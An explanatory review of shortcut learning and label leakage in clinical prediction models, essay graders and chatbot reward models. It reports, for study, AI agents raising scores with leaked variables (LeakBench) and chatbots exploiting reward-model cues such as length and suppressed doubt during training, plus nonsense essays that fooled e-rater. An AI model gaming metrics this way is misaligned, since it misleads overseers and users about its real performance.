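*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared how well a laboratory test's result and its timing predict survival. The study covered 272 kinds of test and 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. The label was whether the records showed the patient as alive three years after the study period. For each kind of test, some models used the result, and others used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of that kind. All the models also used age, sex and race.

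A test's timing predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either one helped. One of those 118 was the white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection.

| White blood cell count | Three-year survival |
|---|---|
| Normal, at 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Low, at 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| High, at 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
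| Low, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| High, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. died more often than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m., because doctors seldom order this test at night unless they are worried. Whether a test was ordered at all also helped predict death. For 211 of the 272 tests, patients who had the test were significantly more likely to die than those who did not. For 22 others, including cholesterol tests from routine check-ups, they were less likely to die.

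The test results still mattered, since the best model used both the result and the timing for 127 of the 210 tests that the team could study in consecutive pairs. The models were deliberately simple and each used only one kind of test, so timing might add less to a model that has the whole record. Some of the predictive value of timing may also be biological, because certain measurements vary over the day.

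*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily glucose rhythm in critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent testing of sicker patients.

Agniel and colleagues argue that the timing of a test order is informative because an order at 4 a.m. reflects a doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, which may not be recorded elsewhere. A model that uses the order benefits from that expertise but can't supply it when no doctor has examined the patient.

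### Models that look over clinicians' shoulders

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how much a model could predict from clinicians' actions. They trained networks on billing records from 42.9 million admissions at 973 US hospitals. These records list what staff did on the first day, such as a heart tracing, two blood cultures or a dose of aspirin. The networks also received basic facts about the patient and the admission, but no test results, vital signs or notes. The team compared the networks with published models that used full medical records.

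| Outcome | AUC from billing records | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The team calls these results close, but for deaths the billing model ranked 11% of pairs wrongly, more than twice the 5% for the full-record models. The comparison did put the billing model at a disadvantage, though. The full-record models were tuned to particular hospitals and had 24 hours of data, while the billing model had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m.

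Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues treat their results as a benchmark that a model should beat before anyone claims it can guide clinicians' decisions about individual patients. Similar scores wouldn't prove that the full-record models rely on clinicians' actions, since those models could do as well using vital signs.

They also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and the doctor rules the condition out. A model that relies on the test having been ordered may still rate the patient as high risk. It agreed with the doctor until the result came back. A model that had captured the doctor's knowledge would then have lowered its rating too. For planning staff and beds, however, it doesn't matter whether the doctors already know what the model predicts.

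### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company, included a sepsis warning model in its medical records software. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) cites the company's chief executive as saying the software serves 54% of US patients. The model updates each patient's risk score every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics.

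Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The team applied official criteria to the records and identified sepsis in 3,766 hospitalizations (4.9%). In 84.8% of these cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (also used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria.

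The team took the model's highest score for each hospitalization up to a chosen moment, then moved that moment earlier. It calculated sensitivity and the share of correct alerts using the cut-off that triggers alerts at Michigan.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
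| Before clinicians ordered any of the four | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model did no better than guessing. About 5% of its alerts were correct, and about 5% of all hospitalizations involved sepsis.

An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, so clinicians' orders do not explain all of the fall. To estimate this effect, the team built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. When they excluded predictions made after clinicians acted, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison model lost 0.09 without using orders, so only the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 loss suggests that it relied on them. This split is rough, because a nurse's score may also reflect suspicion.

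Using the highest score probably exaggerated the fall from 0.87. Patients with sepsis had a median stay of 268 hours, compared with 86 hours for the others, so there were about three times as many chances for a high score over their whole stay. But half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so there were few chances for a high score before then. If the team counted a longer period for patients without sepsis, that could also explain why the lowest AUC is slightly below 0.5.

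A model can also warn of sepsis before the labeled onset time and still be later than clinicians. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models use as their label.

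In response, an Epic spokesperson said that other organizations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it benefited patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*. This is compatible with the Michigan results, because an alert that only repeats one clinician's suspicion could still help if it prompts a colleague to act sooner.

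Epic has since updated the model, and the newer version seems much better at giving early warnings. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2026 validation study in which the newer version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. That study used a different definition of sepsis and didn't treat fluids as a sign that clinicians had acted, so its results aren't directly comparable with the Michigan results. But the Michigan results shouldn't be taken to describe the current model.

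### Label leakage in health records

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that comes from the label or from events that follow it. Kamran and colleagues apply the term to predictions made after treatment begins. Yang, Jiao and colleagues distinguish that problem from the use of information that wouldn't yet exist when the model made its prediction. A developer can find the second problem by checking when each item entered the record. That check wouldn't flag a blood culture that a worried doctor ordered an hour before the prediction, because the order was already available.

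Diagnostic codes are a common source of leakage because hospitals finalize them only after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three simple models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. The models had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98, higher than published models that had far more information about the same patients. The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

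One model also relied heavily on a code for a scratched cornea. The team suggests this is because staff record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. However, their measure of importance doesn't show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 heavily cited studies that built prediction models from MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 used diagnostic codes from that admission, although the documentation for both databases warns against it. The review doesn't show how common the mistake is in studies of private hospital data.

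Written notes can reveal an outcome before it happens. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that doctors often discuss discharge plans in their daily notes. A language model can use these plans to predict when a patient will leave, and removing discharge summaries or obvious words may not remove every clue. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the more extreme example of a model that predicts death as staff disconnect a ventilator, after the family has decided to withdraw care.

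In other cases, the inputs contain the information used to calculate the label. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) examines public datasets for autism screening in which the label comes from a questionnaire score. A model that receives the individual answers needs to learn only the scoring rule to reproduce the label.

*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem with kidney disease. The models it compares were 92.5% to 97.5% accurate without leaked information, and 98.75% to 100% accurate when their inputs included the measurements that define the disease. Doctors also use those measurements, so the more accurate models relied on the same evidence as experts. But their near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that they can predict the disease before a patient meets its definition.

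AI agents now build some clinical models, and an agent can raise its model's score by using leaked variables, which would not be known at the time of prediction. *LeakBench* (2026) provides tasks for checking whether agents do this. Its example uses AUPRC, a measure that reflects both how many cases a model finds and how many of its alarms are correct. AUPRC was 0.242 with information available at admission and 0.444 with leaked variables, such as length of stay and later complications.

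### Shortcuts in imaging products

Most of the imaging shortcuts described so far were found in research models. The exceptions include the melanoma network approved in Europe, which responded to ink, and the two smartphone apps in the audit of skin-cancer classifiers. These cases are too few to show how common shortcuts are in products on the market.

Badgeley and colleagues mention OsteoDetect, a fracture detector from Imagen Technologies. According to a letter from the FDA, readers' AUC rose from 0.84 without the product to 0.89 with it. This is good evidence that the product helps doctors, but it doesn't show what in the X-ray the product responds to.

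### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening programme provides much stronger evidence that AI support is useful. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results for about 106,000 women. Half were assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, and half to screening with AI support.

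The software was Transpara, a commercial product approved in the United States and Europe. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that Transpara sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarizes.

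| Result | With AI support | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29% and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Specificity was equal in both groups, so false alarms were about as common in each, at roughly 15 per 1,000 women without cancer.

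The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Roughly 82 women screened with AI support had interval cancers, compared with roughly 93 screened without it. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable, and the results rule out a larger one, but they don't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

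Sensitivity here counts interval cancers as missed, so with AI support it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Finding more cancers at screening can therefore raise sensitivity even if just as many appear later. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. The favourable end of the confidence interval is a fall of about 0.6, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, and the published results do not cover deaths.

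None of these outcomes measures whether the software agreed with radiologists. Random assignment made the two groups alike except in how their mammograms were read, so the extra cancers found at screening can be attributed to AI support. Software that only repeated the radiologists' own conclusions could have saved them work, but would have been unlikely to help them find more cancers. Software also has fewer recent decisions to copy in screening than in a hospital record, because women are invited to screening rather than sent by a doctor who suspects cancer.

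*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara correctly classifies about half of interval cancers, which the original readers had not detected. A test of agreement with those readers would count these correct classifications as errors.

But the trial tested a procedure that combined software with radiologists, and its results don't show which evidence the software used. Suppose the software judged risk partly from signs of age in the breast tissue. Sending older women's mammograms to two radiologists and younger women's to one could save a lot of work while missing few cancers, and this would rightly count as a benefit in the trial. Age can't fully explain the results, since sensitivity improved consistently across age groups and levels of breast density. A less obvious cue, such as a feature of the images from certain clinics, could still have contributed.

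Another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI without a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). This is better evidence that the software can recognise which women have cancer, but it doesn't show which features the software relies on. To learn that, researchers would have to alter the mammograms and compare the software's responses with radiologists', as Makino and colleagues did with blurred images.

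## Essay graders and models of human preference

Shortcuts also affect text-only models outside medicine. When people mark an essay or choose between two chatbot answers, the label is their judgment of quality, and there is no independent test, such as a biopsy, to show whether they were right. Developers therefore depend heavily on agreement with people to tell whether a model works.

### How software grades essays

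Automated essay scoring began in the 1960s with Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade. The program predicted human raters' scores from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*). Page knew these features were only proxies for quality. A computer couldn't judge whether a student had chosen the right word, but it could count uncommon words, which good writers tend to use more often.

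E-rater, a later system from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), works similarly. It scores an essay by adding up about a dozen features, weighted to best reproduce trained raters' scores. For example, it has measured vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words, and organization and development by the number and length of the essay's sections.

Automated essay graders can agree closely with people. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) tested several trained models on ASAP 2.0, a collection of about 25,000 essays by US students. The kappa between two human raters was 0.745, and the best model reached 0.798. A model can exceed the human figure without judging essays better than the raters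 do, because it learns the tendencies they share and applies them more consistently.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found a correlation of 0.71 between word count and the human scores on ASAP 2.0, so word count alone could account for about half of the variation in the scores (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The link is partly genuine, since people who write well also tend to write more in a timed test, but a student can also add words without improving the essay.

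### Meaningless essays with top scores

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes what happened when essays had the right measurable features but no meaning. Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, built the BABEL generator with three undergraduates in four weeks in 2014. Given up to three keywords, it writes nonsense essays full of long, rare words, with sentences such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

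Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to a practice site for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, where e-rater scored them on a scale from 1 to 6. All 38 scored between 4 and 6, and 16 got a 6, including the one about gravity. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Three other scoring systems also gave BABEL essays high scores.

The BABEL test resembles the tests that withheld the image from a medical question. Its essays kept the cues but lacked what a human rater is supposed to judge, and they still scored high.

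ETS researchers confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and its checks for suspicious essays flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new grammar and coherence features, gave lower scores on three of the tasks, but the researchers acknowledged that these were still much too high.

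One defence of e-rater is that people also read the essays in important exams. On the GRE, as Perelman notes in *BABEL Generator*, e-rater supplies only one of the two scores. If it differs greatly from the human rater's, ETS sends the essay to other experts and usually discards the e-rater score. This protects the exam result because the human rater notices when an essay is nonsense, not because e-rater does.

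The other was a new filter that separated BABEL essays from real ones without error in a test on 41,260 essays. When the team ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90. Human raters had already judged 89 of these unscorable or given them a 1, so the filter would rarely inconvenience an honest student.

But the filter detects only BABEL's style of nonsense. BABEL uses such rare words that the vocabulary measurements of its essays don't overlap with those of real essays. Perelman replied that no student could use BABEL in an exam anyway. He was concerned about students who memorize rare words and pad their essays, which the filter would probably miss. However, a few rare words don't seem to help much. In an earlier ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores didn't change.

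Evidence from real candidates is more worrying. Perelman cites a 2012 ETS study in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China on average more than half a point higher than human raters did. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorize long passages. A human rater may notice that such a passage doesn't fit the question, while e-rater gives it credit for grammar and structure. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses* (2025) describes later efforts to detect memorized text.

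*AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) reports that e-rater gave AI-written GRE essays higher scores than trained raters did. Hao, a research director at ETS, explains that students who write grammatically and organize their essays well usually reason well too, so e-rater could use language as an indirect sign of reasoning. Generative AI, however, can produce essays with excellent language and a weak argument. Hao argues that e-rater isn't flawed and that the assumptions behind it have changed. But a grader that had learned what the raters know would have lowered its scores for weak reasoning, as the raters did.

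### Graders based on language models

Large language models can grade an essay from written instructions, without training on raters' scores. Li, Chen and colleagues reviewed 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025 and found that the models' agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, depending on the model, the task and the instructions.

In the tests by Kucia and colleagues, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a kappa of 0.60 on ASAP 2.0, well below the specially trained systems. Its scores correlated less with essay length (0.47) than the human scores did (0.71). The researchers take this as a sign that the model follows the scoring criteria more strictly than people do. It could also mean that the model's scores are noisier, since noise weakens any correlation. On a separate collection of essays by English learners, the model's scores correlated more with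 length (0.33) than the human scores did (0.18).

*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the models it tested can't yet grade school-leaving exams without human oversight. The study left out the leading commercial models, which may do better.

A grader can agree better with human raters while following their criteria less closely. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) edited essays in eight ways, such as adding spelling mistakes, simplifying the vocabulary or shuffling the sentences. They compared language models such as GPT-4 with smaller models trained on human raters' scores. The smaller models agreed better with the raters but responded poorly to shuffling, which destroys an essay's argument. The language models agreed less but responded to changes in accuracy, complexity and organization, which are all in the scoring criteria.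 Some language models achieved both agreement and sensitivity to these changes after they received scored examples or further training.

Newer chatbots may also notice nonsense that e-rater missed. In *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, an informal test by the education blog Curmudgucation, the free version of ChatGPT called a BABEL passage "semantically unstable" but also praised the author's ambition. The blogger asked for feedback and rewrites, not scores, so the test is weak evidence about grading.

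### How a reward model learns people's preferences

Chatbot developers can't ask people to judge every answer a chatbot gives during training. Instead, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. The people are often ordinary users or paid annotators, not experts. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the scores determine the predicted chance that a person would choose answer A over answer B:

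chance of choosing A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how much these scores depend on length, used three datasets, of which only WebGPT had labels from human raters. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer matched 55.7% of the raters' choices, and a trained reward model matched 61.5%. Guessing would match 50%, so choosing the longer answer achieved about half of the reward model's advantage over chance.

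The reward model did seem to rely on length. Among answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the team discarded training pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, a new reward model matched only 52.6% of choices, although it also had less data to learn from. But much of the reliance on length was unnecessary, because when the team instead added pairs in which one answer belonged to another question, the correlation fell to 0.35 and agreement rose slightly, to 62.5%.

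### Newer reward models and their corrections

Length still biases reward models, but some newer ones prefer short answers to long ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where they could lengthen a solution without making it wrong. An older model chose the correct solution over an incorrect one far more often when the correct one was long. Several newer models did worse when it was long, and sometimes scored a short, wrong solution higher. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected.

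The same team found that all five models penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks as other possible cues.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers in which people had rejected the longer one, even though it had at least as much formatting. The models matched people's choices in only 32.8% of these pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the researchers selected only pairs in which people rejected the longer answer, even a model that gave length its proper weight would do worse here than usual. The result shows that the models relied on length, formatting or something that accompanies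 them, but it doesn't show how much of that reliance was unjustified.

The correction finds the directions in a reward model's internal numbers that correlate with attributes such as length, confidence and flattery, then reduces their influence on the score. It raised the average match to 50.8%, which is still about as good as guessing on these difficult pairs.

### What happens when a chatbot trains against the score

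A reward model that overvalues length makes a limited number of mistakes on a fixed set of answers. Training a chatbot against it changes the answers themselves. In theory, the best a chatbot can do under the usual penalty is:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score / β)

β determines how strongly the penalty holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. Suppose a bulleted list adds one point to an answer's score without improving it, and the chatbot originally uses lists in 10% of its answers. With β at 0.5, training would raise this to 45%, and with β at 0.25, to 86%. Lists may have accompanied better answers in the original data because careful writers used them. Once the chatbot adds them to almost everything, they no longer indicate a better answer.

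Singhal and colleagues observed something similar with length. Training against the WebGPT reward model lengthened a chatbot's average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in score remained. That figure is rough because few answers were close enough in length to compare, but it was still only 15% when training more strongly penalized the chatbot for departing from its original behavior.

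The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Language-model judges preferred the resulting chatbot to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained on the real reward model. The judges may also favour long answers. However, the length-trained chatbot's answers averaged only 118 tokens, so length alone doesn't explain its success. The researchers suspect that the penalty for straying from the original model led the chatbot to write more descriptive answers rather than pad them.

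Liu, Miao and colleagues ran a more recent version of this experiment on two small chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

| Chatbot and measure | Before training | Trained on original reward model | Trained on corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average words | 274 | 331 | 285 |
| Qwen3-4B, quality | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, average words | 301 | 318 | 291 |
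| Llama-3.2-3B, quality | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

With the original reward model, Qwen's answers became 21% longer but hardly improved. The correction kept both chatbots' answers shorter but improved quality only for Qwen.

Correcting a chatbot's reliance on one cue can also push it towards another, just as the networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays relied on new cues when researchers removed the old ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot with a penalty for each token. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy.

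Expressions of doubt are probably cut first because they take up space and reward models already score them lower. This explains the confidence better than it explains the lost accuracy, some of which may have come from having less room to work out an answer.

A test on a fixed set of answers can miss this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such test can always tell a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses four chatbots with different initial habits, all trained against the same corrected reward model. The fixed test gives the same result in all four cases because neither the reward model nor the test answers change, but two of the chatbots improve and two get worse. One chatbot in each pair has started to exploit a new cue.

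The team reviewed 30 published studies of corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. They recommend training a chatbot against the corrected reward model, or using that model to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring at least length, confidence, flattery and correctness. Even then, the chatbot could be exploiting an unmeasured cue.

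## Arguments over what agreement with experts shows

People trust reward models, essay graders and X-ray networks for much the same reason. They see that a model's answers match human judgments, and they conclude that the model has learned what those humans know. Written out, the inference has three steps:

1. The model's answers agree closely with experts' labels on unseen cases.
2. A model that had not captured the experts' knowledge would be unlikely to agree so closely.
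3. So the model has probably captured their knowledge.

The argument's second step, which people seldom state, is that a model needs the experts' knowledge to agree with them closely. This is the weak step, because a model can also agree closely by relying on chest drains, hospital markers or giveaway wording.

### How far agreement should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the mistake. It multiplies the odds that someone assigned to a claim before seeing a result by a ratio:

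new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if it is false)

The following figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have captured the experts' knowledge or to rely on a shortcut. A model with the knowledge has a 0.90 chance of reaching some high level of agreement on an internal test. A model with the shortcut has a 0.85 chance, because the shortcut works almost as well on cases from the same hospital. If the model reaches that level, the probability that it captured the knowledge is:

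(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.51

High agreement has raised the developer's probability that the model has the knowledge from 0.50 to 0.51. Suppose the developer then tests the model on cases where the suspected cue and the disease conflict. A model with the knowledge could still fail, since such cases may be harder or unfamiliar, so its chance of passing is 0.80. A model with the shortcut has a 0.10 chance. The probability that the model has the knowledge rises to 0.89 if it passes and drops to 0.19 if it fails.

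More internal testing can't replace the second test. To learn as much as they would from that test, the developer would need about 36 independent results as weak as the first. Further tests on the same hospital's cases aren't independent, because a model that passes once by using a shortcut will keep passing.

The 0.85 depends on which cues the data contain. If the developers had removed most of those cues, so that a model without the knowledge had only a 0.20 chance of agreeing so closely, the same agreement would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.82. The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who began at 0.20 would reach only 0.68 after both of the original tests.

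Treating capture and shortcut as rivals is also too simple, because many models use both. Kina and Petersen's pneumothorax network relied on the chest drain when the drain and the disease conflicted, but it had also learned some real signs of the disease. The developer of such a model needs to measure how much the shortcut and the real signs each contribute.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion without using a starting probability. In Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), she writes that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding the claim's flaws. An internal test can't find a shortcut that works in all of its cases, but matching patients could, and it revealed a difference between the two hip-fracture models.

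Agreement with experts is stronger evidence of understanding in a person than in a model. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that people misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. A trainee who can't recognise a collapsed lung, for example, is unlikely to pass an exam by recognising the hospital's scanner. If 10% of such trainees would pass, compared with 90% of those who can recognise a collapsed lung, a pass raises the probability that a trainee has this knowledge from 0.50 to 0.90. The exam works equally well for a model only if models misunderstand the concept in the same ways as people.

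The team tested seven language models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they misjudged more than a quarter of the yes/no examples, where guessing would get half wrong, and failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example. Newer models may do better. The team also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, but students often recite definitions they can't apply. Still, the argument requires only the weaker claim that models can pass tests in ways the examiners didn't foresee, as the text-only model that beat radiologists did.

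### Comparing mistakes instead of scores

Two readers who are both usually right will usually agree, whatever their methods, so their mistakes are more informative about whether they work the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency, which is high when two readers tend to be right and wrong on the same cases.

If two readers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They will therefore be right or wrong together on 82% of cases by chance, and only agreement beyond that is evidence of a similar approach. Error consistency measures this excess agreement by applying Cohen's kappa to whether each answer was right.

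In 100 cases, each of these readers makes ten mistakes. By chance they would share about one of them and match on 82 cases. If they share four, they match on 88 cases, and their error consistency is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. It rises to 1 if they share all ten.

The team applied the measure to everyday objects, with ordinary observers instead of experts. Ten people and a set of image networks sorted altered pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. The table shows results for 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

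| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet (a network from 2012) | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The developers of CORnet-S modelled it on the brain and called it the best current model of the part of the primate visual system that recognises objects. Surprisingly, its mistakes resembled those of an ordinary network far more than those of people. The gap between people and networks varied, though, and on silhouettes the more accurate networks also made more human-like mistakes.

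Geirhos and colleagues call similar mistakes a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. For example, the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort always return the same list but follow different steps.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets error consistency in terms of copying. If one reader copies some of another's results and otherwise performs independently, and the two are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share of results copied. A value of 0.33 therefore corresponds to copying a third of the results.

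Error consistency is harder to interpret when two readers differ in accuracy. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, they can't score above 0.62, however similar their methods. If exactly one reader is perfect, the score is always zero. A radiologist whose labels are used as the correct answers is perfect by definition, so the score with any imperfect model is zero. Researchers need an independent answer, such as a biopsy result, and the collections that take their labels from radiology reports don't supply one.

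The measure also requires many cases. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. They recommend using at least 1,000 cases that are difficult enough for readers to get about a quarter wrong. When they reanalysed an earlier comparison of people with 52 networks, the difference between people and networks remained, but many of the differences among networks could have been noise.

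### Whether reliability is enough

A hospital might object that it only needs a model to be right, just as it uses calculators without asking how they multiply. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, by the philosopher Emily Sullivan, has an example that supports this objection, although she uses it for a different purpose. A program can compute a factorial, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, in two quite different ways. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't have to know which way the program uses, as long as the same inputs give the same outputs. The hospital could also cite the Swedish mammography trial, where AI support helped radiologists find more cancers even though nobody knew which features the software relied on.

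A model that relies on a shortcut doesn't meet the condition about inputs and outputs. The two factorial programs agree on every number anyone could enter, but such a model agrees with the experts only where the cue accompanies the disease. Mancoridis and colleagues state the usual guarantee, which is that a model that gets 95% right on a random sample should get about 95% right on another sample from the same source. The guarantee doesn't cover a different hospital or each group of patients within the first hospital, so a model can meet it and still miss most of the untreated pneumothoraces.

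Someone who cares only about reliability still has to find out where the model is reliable. Knowing which features the model uses is one way to predict this. A large trial that measures the model's results directly in each setting gives better evidence of this than any study of features. But a trial takes years, and its findings may no longer apply once a hospital changes its scanners or software.

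Agreement with experts also matters less under this position than it might seem to. If only being right matters, the best test is to compare the model's output with what later happened to the patients, because experts' labels are sometimes wrong.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between performance, which is what a creature or machine does, and competence, which is the knowledge behind it. A machine can perform as well as people for different reasons, without the same competence, as the horse Clever Hans did. Firestone treats this as the familiar case and spends most of the paper on the opposite one, in which a machine has the knowledge but fails to show it.

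When psychologists show babies an object floating without support, the babies stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect objects to fall, but still drop their toys because they can't control their hands well enough to act on that expectation.

Firestone finds similar cases among machines. Researchers can make an image network mistake a cat for a dog by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. People may miss the change because the human eye blurs fine detail before the brain receives it, so the mistake may be weaker evidence than it seems that networks and people see very differently. In one experiment he describes, researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks. To fool these networks, they had to make alterations that people could see, and people who glimpsed the altered cat tended to call it a dog too.

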